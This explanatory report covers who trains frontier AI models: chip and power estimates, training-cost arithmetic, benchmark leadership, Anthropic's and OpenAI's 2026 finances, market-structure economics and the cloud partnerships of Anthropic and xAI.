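# Who can train frontier AI models: a few large developers and the start-ups trying to join them

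## What it takes to train a frontier model, and who does it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most companies that sell AI products pay to build on somebody else's model. The few that train frontier models themselves are called frontier developers. Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into new laboratories, such as Safe Superintelligence, that want to join them or try a different approach. The number of frontier developers matters to governments and to people who worry about dangerous AI. A handful of companies is easier to supervise and may find it easier to agree on restraint, but it also leaves a powerful technology in very few hands. People disagree about whether having fewer developers would be safer.

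The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, text and other data are split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Thousands of chips pass these tokens through the network and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Answering users once the model is on sale, known as inference, requires the same sort of chips.

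### What a developer needs

To train a frontier model, a developer first needs chips. Developers run several generations of them from several makers, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing power ("compute") each developer has, converts them all into equivalents of one processor, the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real workloads never reach peak speed, and some chips fall further short of it than others, so the unit is only a rough guide to useful work.

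Chips need electricity, so a developer's computing capacity can be measured in gigawatts. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its capacity over time in this way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That 1.9 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Over those two years, OpenAI's power capacity grew nine- or tenfold, while its computing power grew about seventeenfold because newer chips do more work per watt.

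Data is harder to count. Developers collect text and other material, and they also spend compute on synthetic data, which existing models generate to train new ones. Researchers are scarce too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that when Meta set out to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to some of the people he wanted to hire and offered them enormous pay packages. He also promised his new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", which suggests that a company short of chips will find it harder to hire.

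The developer also has to commit money early. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. In April 2026, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of new computing capacity, which will arrive over a number of years. A company that signs such a contract does not yet know how good the models it trains with that capacity will be, or how much customers will pay to use them.

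### From parameters to dollars

A rule of thumb gives the size of a pre-training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP needed per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about 4. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the training tokens would quadruple that number.

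Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, and for these models, the rule's N counts only the active parameters. The rule covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the attempts it learns from, and generating them takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula:

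cost = C ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, makes a convenient example because Epoch AI has an estimate for it, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though one with the label "Speculative". Suppose that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour:

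- 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours
- 350 million chip-hours × $2 = about $700 million
- 350 million chip-hours ÷ 200,000 chips = about 1,740 hours, or 72 days

Each of those inputs could be substantially wrong. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the example assumes 40 per cent utilisation. Denain and Wu assumed only 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training by two Chinese companies, partly because the companies used a variant of the chip with slower memory and connections. At 20 per cent, Grok 4's bill would double to $1.4 billion and the run would take nearly five months. Reinforcement learning is even less efficient because so much of it is generating text, and Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent. If half of Grok 4's operations had been reinforcement learning at 10 per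 cent, the total would be about 880 million chip-hours, or $1.75 billion.

The assumed price of $2 an hour is less of a concern. It matches the general rental rate around 2024, and a range of $1.50 to $3 gives a cost of $520 million to just over $1 billion. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which would raise the cost of the same run to about $900 million. But xAI owned most of its chips, so it did not pay an hourly rate for them. The $700 million is what it would have cost to rent chips for the same hours, whereas an owner has to pay for the chips and the building before training starts.

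### The final run and the rest of the bill

All of this pays for only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that, a developer runs experiments at smaller scales, generates synthetic data, tests ideas that fail and trains models that it never releases.

Epoch AI tried to separate the two kinds of spending for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, the company's compute bill that year included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled that figure and added the $3 billion for training, which gave $5 billion for research and development. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's releases, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o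 and o3. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Such estimates are loose, since multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total.

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. The two-year assumption is also a guess. But if the $1 billion was the whole year's research cost, the total falls to $4 billion and the final runs' share rises only to about 12 per cent, so most of the money goes elsewhere either way.

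This could still have been peculiar to OpenAI, so Denain and Wu checked it against two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Z.ai had spent $216 million over a year, an estimated 12.3 per cent of it on final runs. MiniMax had spent $141 million, 22.6 per cent of it on final runs, but about 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from a single video model, for which estimates range from $5 million to $51 million. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs would probably make up a larger share of computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

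So the cost of a final run is a poor guide to the cost of being a frontier developer. If OpenAI's ratio held for a company that spent $700 million on final runs in a year, its research compute would cost around $7 billion. Public discussion of legal compute thresholds usually concerns only the final run. The ratio also matters for companies trying to catch up, because a company that can learn from the leaders which ideas work should be able to skip some of the exploration. That possibility made the Chinese developer DeepSeek famous. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with it and Z.ai's share is not, but Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

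Developers also need compute for inference, and that need has grown. Epoch estimates from reported figures that by 2025 OpenAI was splitting its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users.

### Who has built the best models

Benchmark results are one way to identify the developers at the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. Epoch AI lists the record-holders since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, in one series for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for the rest. All 23 models in the two series up to June 2026 came from three companies. OpenAI made 14, Google five and Anthropic four. OpenAI took first place again in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data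 Insights*, although Fable 5.1 kept the lead on software engineering.

No new developers have joined the group, but the lead within it changes quickly. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, while the 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts a change of leader even when the gain is well within the margin of error, so some of these changes may be noise.

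The same margin of error makes "only three" less secure than it looks. Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, when the record stood at 147.5, a difference too small to mean anything. Had the benchmarks fallen slightly differently, xAI would be on the list. A looser test is to count every developer whose best model stood within ten points of the record, which at the recent pace of 14 points a year is about eight and a half months of progress. At the start of August 2026, when the record was Claude Fable 5's 162.5, eight developers passed:

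- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google
- xAI and Meta
- Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all Chinese

Z.ai missed the cut-off by half a point, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab missed it by a little over two. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a slightly wider band would include more developers. Moonshot and Alibaba both scored higher at that date than xAI, Meta and every Google model in the table.

Spending more on a final training run does not guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, though its figures for both models are speculative. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored about three points higher. Until then, OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation, and Epoch AI treats GPT-5 as an exception. Better methods, and the experiments that find them, can apparently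 substitute for a larger run, at least for a while.

### Who uses the computers, and who owns them

Frontier developers can also be counted by how much compute they have. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic had 1 million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Compute was harder to estimate for the laboratories inside Google and Meta because their parent companies use the same chips for other things. The September 2026 update gives a median estimate for each of the five and lists xAI as SpaceXAI, since it had by then become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

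| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, with some rented |
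| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres |

The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. OpenAI's figure comes from its own disclosure, and a separate estimate based on its reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 is similar. Anthropic's figure depends partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, guessed Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main unknown is how the parent company divides its chips, so nobody outside Google can say whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more. Chinese developers are missing. Epoch says this is largely because its research is incomplete, and that it would count developers with fewer resources as frontier developers if their models were competitive.

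The five seem to have a smaller share of the world's compute than their fame suggests. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five had 38 per cent of them, based on median estimates that add up to 6.1 million. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the share is just over half. Epoch judged in May that the five together probably had less than half, which seems right, but the margin is too small to be sure. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had some 15 to 20 per cent. The rest of the world's chips went to smaller language-model companies, to open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and to work such as image generation, biology and selecting advertisements and posts.

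Ownership is far more concentrated. Hyperscalers are companies with very large data centres, and most of these companies rent out computing. Epoch AI calculates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

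OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for 18 of the 23 records, own almost none of this. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only stand-alone developer that owned most of what it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It is encouraging for new laboratories that a company can reach the top without building data centres, but they may have to depend on a competitor for computing. Google, for example, rents Anthropic the chips that Claude runs on, while selling Gemini, a rival to Claude.

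Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. That figure excludes computers they rent abroad and smuggled chips. The number of smuggled chips may be considerable, though Epoch doubts that they come close to closing the gap. Even so, three of the eight developers in the ten-point band are Chinese.

How concentrated frontier development is therefore depends on the measure. A regulator who wants to know whose models might be the first to do something dangerous should look at the records, which give three companies. To see whom a limit on compute would affect, the regulator should look at ownership, which gives five companies, of which only Google is also among the three. Counting every developer whose models are less than a year behind gives eight or more, in two countries.

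The share of compute in use could change fastest. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch calculates, in what it calls a naïve illustration, that if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20 per cent of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Quadrupling their compute every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. In late 2026 the two companies were still growing faster than the rest. The computing power of newly sold chips was growing about 2.5 times a year, while spending on compute was tripling every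 year at OpenAI and, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, quadrupling at Anthropic.

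## What Anthropic's accounts show about the cost of staying at the frontier

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document in which a company must disclose its finances before selling shares to the American public. A week later it added results for the third quarter. Before the prospectus, people had to rely on leaks, court testimony and outside estimates to learn what it costs to stay among the leading developers. Anthropic's accounts are especially useful because AI models are its whole business, whereas Google and Meta report the finances of their AI models together with those of advertising.

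### Revenue, compute and cash

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, almost twelve times its 2024 revenue, according to *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026). It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and another $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026). The first-quarter column and the third-quarter compute bill were calculated by subtracting one published total from another.

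| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.4 | $2.1 | $1.7 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, meaning that revenue exceeded the cost of running the business, but it made an operating loss in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the company's two reasons for the loss. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of the quarter's compute bill, at short notice, which costs significantly more than buying capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it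 would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and its own use of its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down spending for the first half of 2026, when compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion. Running Claude cost $2.4 billion for paying customers and at most $640 million for free users. That leaves at least $5.9 billion, or about two-thirds, for the internal uses. The split is partly an estimate, because Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them.

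Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the half-year, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company "has spent very little money", since it has raised $141 billion and still has most of it. That is true of its past spending, but Anthropic pays for most of its capacity only as it arrives, and most of what it has ordered has not arrived yet.

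### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. A change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can swap the loan for ten shares. While the shares are worth $10 each, the note is worth about $100. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $500, because the investor can exchange it for ten shares worth that much. The company has to record the note at its new value, so its liabilities rise by $400 and it books a $400 loss, even though no cash has left the company. When the investor converts, the company issues ten new shares and the liability disappears.

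The other shareholders do bear a cost, because their share of the company shrinks. But the charge has nothing to do with what it costs to train or run a model, and it grows when the company does well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) lists charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, as Anthropic's valuation climbed. By the end of September 2026 the net loss for the year had reached $104.0 billion, of which $94.3 billion was this kind of revaluation. Another $10.4 billion came mainly from the accounting for financing deals with partners. The operating loss for the same nine months was $1.3 billion, which is a much better guide to whether the business covers its costs.

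### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has spent so far. The October prospectus left the total commitment blank, so journalists calculated their own totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that they counted different things. Anthropic then filled in the total, which was larger than any of the journalists' figures.

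| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Bloomberg, in Hindustan Times | Compute and infrastructure agreements made since the end of 2025, lasting from one year to 20 |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, in IBTimes UK | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft; about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for more capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
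| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Nine deals described in the prospectus, with minimums, maximums and estimates added together |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, in Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which appears to be a mistake. On that date, Anthropic had about $55 billion in minimum purchase commitments and about $50 billion in leases that had not yet begun.

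Some of these commitments are much harder to leave than others. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion through 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave those contracts early only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. From early 2027, it can give 90 days' notice to end its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, to rent the Colossus data centres that xAI built.

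An investor can learn more from the due dates than from the total. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, the latter averaging about $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio while spending $105 billion a year on compute, it would need annual revenue of about $180 billion, compared with the third quarter's annualized $68 billion.

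At the third quarter's growth rate of 47 per cent in three months, Anthropic would close that gap in about eight months, but that rate was down from 144 per cent the quarter before. If a developer orders capacity for tenfold growth in a year and gets fivefold growth instead, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast early in 2026, "then you go bankrupt". Growth of 47 per cent a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic has far too much cash for such a shortfall to bankrupt it soon. Even so, its growth rate can fall by two-thirds in one quarter, which leaves it little room between ordering too little capacity, then paying short-notice prices for more, and ordering too much.

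### The November listing

Investors were willing to fund Anthropic. The company had offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83. This raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the sale price, while the exchange's main index fell by more than 2 per cent. At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its founders keep control through a special class of shares.

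Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about $79.4 billion of the IPO money went to Anthropic. The rest went to shareholders who sold. Anthropic's share alone would cover every commitment due by September 2027. Seven companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers or would-be suppliers, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offer price once the listing went through. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

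### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports figures from audited statements that he saw and says the *Financial Times* verified. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports the same totals, citing the *Financial Times*.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
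|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| General and administrative | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |

OpenAI's net loss for 2025, the year it became a for-profit company, also includes a $41.6 billion revaluation of convertible interests and warrants. That is why some articles give its loss as $20.9 billion and others as $38.5 billion, the net loss after other owners' share. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. About $10.6 billion of this was for research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely means training.

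The two companies' finances diverged in 2026. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its adjusted operating margin was minus 109 per cent, while Anthropic's was plus 15 per cent. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI will use up another $40 billion in 2027 even if its revenue triples to $105 billion, as it expects. OpenAI's projections deserve some caution. In October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

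Free users probably account for part of the difference. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, so OpenAI runs its models for more than a billion people who pay nothing. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap this explains without a breakdown of OpenAI's 2026 costs. Two companies can evidently have very different costs even when their best models are only a couple of points apart on Epoch's index.

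### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Economists call this a fixed cost. Serving users is a variable cost, since every answer takes some computing. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving one unit and q the number of units sold, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to run for each unit of a million tokens. A developer that sells one billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, and one that sells ten billion has an average cost of $1.10. If two developers each trained such a model and split the ten billion units evenly, both would have an average cost of $1.20, because together they would have spent an extra $1 billion on training.

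A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in their 2023 paper *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training is very expensive, running a trained model is cheap by comparison, and one general-purpose model can do many jobs, so its owner can spread the training cost over a very large market. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where training costs less.

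Falling average cost does not by itself settle how many firms survive. That also depends on how fiercely they compete on price. If all models were identical and any developer could serve everybody, customers would go to the cheapest. The price would drop to the cost of serving, nobody could recover the cost of training, and at most one developer could stay. The standard textbook model is milder. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price settles at whatever level sells the total. If customers spend a fixed amount S, and n identical firms share it, each firm sells S/n. Each keeps a fraction 1/n of its sales after variable costs, because more rivals mean thinner margins. A firm therefore earns S/n² towards its fixed cost F. New firms enter as long as that exceeds F, which gives

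n = √(S/F)

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Number of firms n | Sales per firm | Fraction kept | Earned towards F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1/5 | 4 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 1/10 | 4 |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 80 | 1/5 | 16 |

If the market quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same, the number of firms doubles from five to ten. If the fixed cost also quadruples, the number stays at five and each firm becomes four times as large.

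The economist John Sutton explained in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* why fixed costs often rise with the size of the market. Some are needed to enter the market at all, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory. Firms choose to take on others, such as extra spending on research or advertising to make a product more attractive, and cannot get that money back if they leave the market. Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs because competition determines how large they are. A firm gains more from having the best product in a bigger market, so firms outspend each other until the extra revenue has gone into higher fixed costs. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. In industries with little advertising, larger markets could support many more firms, whereas heavily advertised industries stayed concentrated however large the market was.

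In one version of Sutton's model customers buy whatever gives the most quality for the money, and making a product 1 per cent better raises the fixed cost by γ per cent. In a very large market, the number of firms then settles where

(n − 1)²/n = γ/2

Market size no longer appears in the formula, so a huge market for AI would not necessarily make room for more frontier developers. If γ is 6.4, there is room for five firms, and if it is about 2.7, there is room for three. A lower γ means that quality is cheaper to improve, so each firm gains more by outspending the others and fewer can survive. Nobody has measured γ for AI models, so the formula cannot predict how many frontier developers there will be.

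### How well the theory fits

Anthropic's accounts fit the simple theory's prediction of falling average costs well. In the first half of 2025 the company spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, or $1.03 for every dollar of revenue. A year later that spending had grown fivefold but was only 36 cents per dollar of revenue. Serving costs fell more steeply, from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15. The theory does not predict this drop because it treats the cost of serving each unit as constant. More efficient models and chips may explain some of it, and so may higher prices, which raise revenue for the same amount of use.

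Anthropic's accounts also show signs of Sutton's escalation, since the company is promising to spend in proportion to its market. Its revenue grew 8.3-fold, from about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, its purchase commitments and future leases grew 8.5-fold, from about $105 billion to $895 billion. The match is partly luck, and the commitments are not all fixed cost, because much of the capacity will serve customers.

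Sutton's theory also requires customers to move to better products, and they seem to. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. He takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to those rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. On that view, a developer that stopped spending would soon lose the revenue that pays for its commitments, and one that slowed down alone would face the same commercial problem.

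The evidence is weaker if we count only money already spent. Anthropic's research compute grew fivefold while its revenue grew fourteenfold, and OpenAI's research and development rose 2.5 times in 2025 while its revenue rose 3.5 times. If the whole market had grown as fast as Anthropic, it would have room for about 1.7 times as many firms under the textbook formula. The market presumably grew more slowly, since Anthropic was taking business from others. Sutton's theory concerns where a market ends up, and this market is still changing very fast.

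The theory is least accurate on margins. In the textbook model, five equal firms each keep 20 per cent of their sales after variable costs. Anthropic kept 85 per cent after serving costs, and 66 per cent after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. If it faced four equal competitors selling the same product, they should have undercut its prices long ago.

One reason frontier developers have not cut prices to win the whole market is that none has enough chips to serve it. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. An ordinary software company, by contrast, can supply the whole world at almost no extra cost. The products also differ. Anthropic is strong in programming and OpenAI in consumer use, so a price cut by one does not take away all of the other's customers. High margins let a developer cover its fixed costs with only part of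 the market, so several can survive. This protection may weaken as more chips become available. Price cuts in new versions and contractual discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

A monopolist would also need a lasting lead. The median record on Epoch's index stood for about seven weeks, so a developer that outspends everyone on one model does not lead for long. The formula also assumes that firms leave when they cannot cover their fixed costs, but OpenAI's investors have so far covered its losses, and Google and Meta can draw on advertising revenue. There may therefore be more frontier developers today than the market can sustain.

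### Suppliers who are also investors, resellers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also help keep Anthropic in business, but their position is awkward. All three rent it computers, own part of it and sell Claude to their customers, while they also offer competing AI models.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion. Many businesses buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company then bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The fees Anthropic paid to partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. If the cloud companies received all of that, it came to about a third of what customers spent on Claude through them.

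Critics call such arrangements circular. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which then spends the $10 billion on that company's computers. The cloud company gets its money back, reports $10 billion of revenue and owns shares in the developer. In effect, it has exchanged the use of its chips for those shares. This can be sensible, since a young developer gets computers it could not otherwise afford and the supplier shares the risk. But the $10 billion looks like demand from an outside customer, and if the developer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its customer. Outsiders also struggle to tell how much of a supplier's business comes from such deals. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors found that Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon appeared in those companies' filings only inside much larger totals.

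Circular funding, in which investors' money returns to them as payment for compute, can explain only part of Anthropic's spending. Amazon and Google have invested or committed about $76 billion, while Anthropic owes them at least $231 billion for compute. Even if Anthropic spent all of their investment on that compute, two-thirds of the bill would have to come from customers or other investors.

In some of Anthropic's computing deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chip designer Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day of the prospectus. Anthropic does not owe the lenders directly, but it warned investors that it could lose contracted capacity if its partners cannot raise the money to buy the chips.

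Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had used their powers to demand documents about three earlier partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Their January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud companies had received significant equity, a share of revenue, and certain rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to have exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud and received discounted computing in return. The two sides also shared technical and commercial information.

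The staff saw three possible harms to competition. Other companies might find it harder to get chips and engineers, developers might find it harder to change supplier, and the cloud companies might learn things about a rival that nobody else could. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Judging from Anthropic's accounts, the second worry has eased in one respect. The company now spreads its work across four kinds of chip and several suppliers, using software that took years to build, so no single cloud company can easily force bad terms on it. But the minimum payments tie it to its largest suppliers until 2033 or later. The third worry has probably grown along with the cloud companies' share of sales. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms, and could favour their own models or put their own compute needs first.

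The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Anthropic's early partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024 and did not open a full merger investigation into either. It cleared the Amazon partnership in September because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million that the law then required and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. In November it found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. Anthropic's worldwide revenue that year was about $390 million. It now takes in that much in roughly two days, so it is probably no longer small enough for a new deal to avoid review on that basis.

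## How xAI entered with capital and came to rent computers to a rival

SpaceX is an odd supplier for Anthropic because xAI built the Colossus data centres to compete with Anthropic. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when ChatGPT and Claude were already on the market. In July 2025, its Grok 4 model came within a point of the record on Epoch's index. Ten months later, Musk was renting a data centre to Anthropic that held nearly half of the computing power xAI had used at the end of 2025.

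### How xAI caught up

Musk could raise money for xAI before it had much to sell. The company announced funding rounds of $6 billion each in May and December 2024, raised $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it as debt, and announced a $20 billion round in January 2026. The total is about $42 billion.

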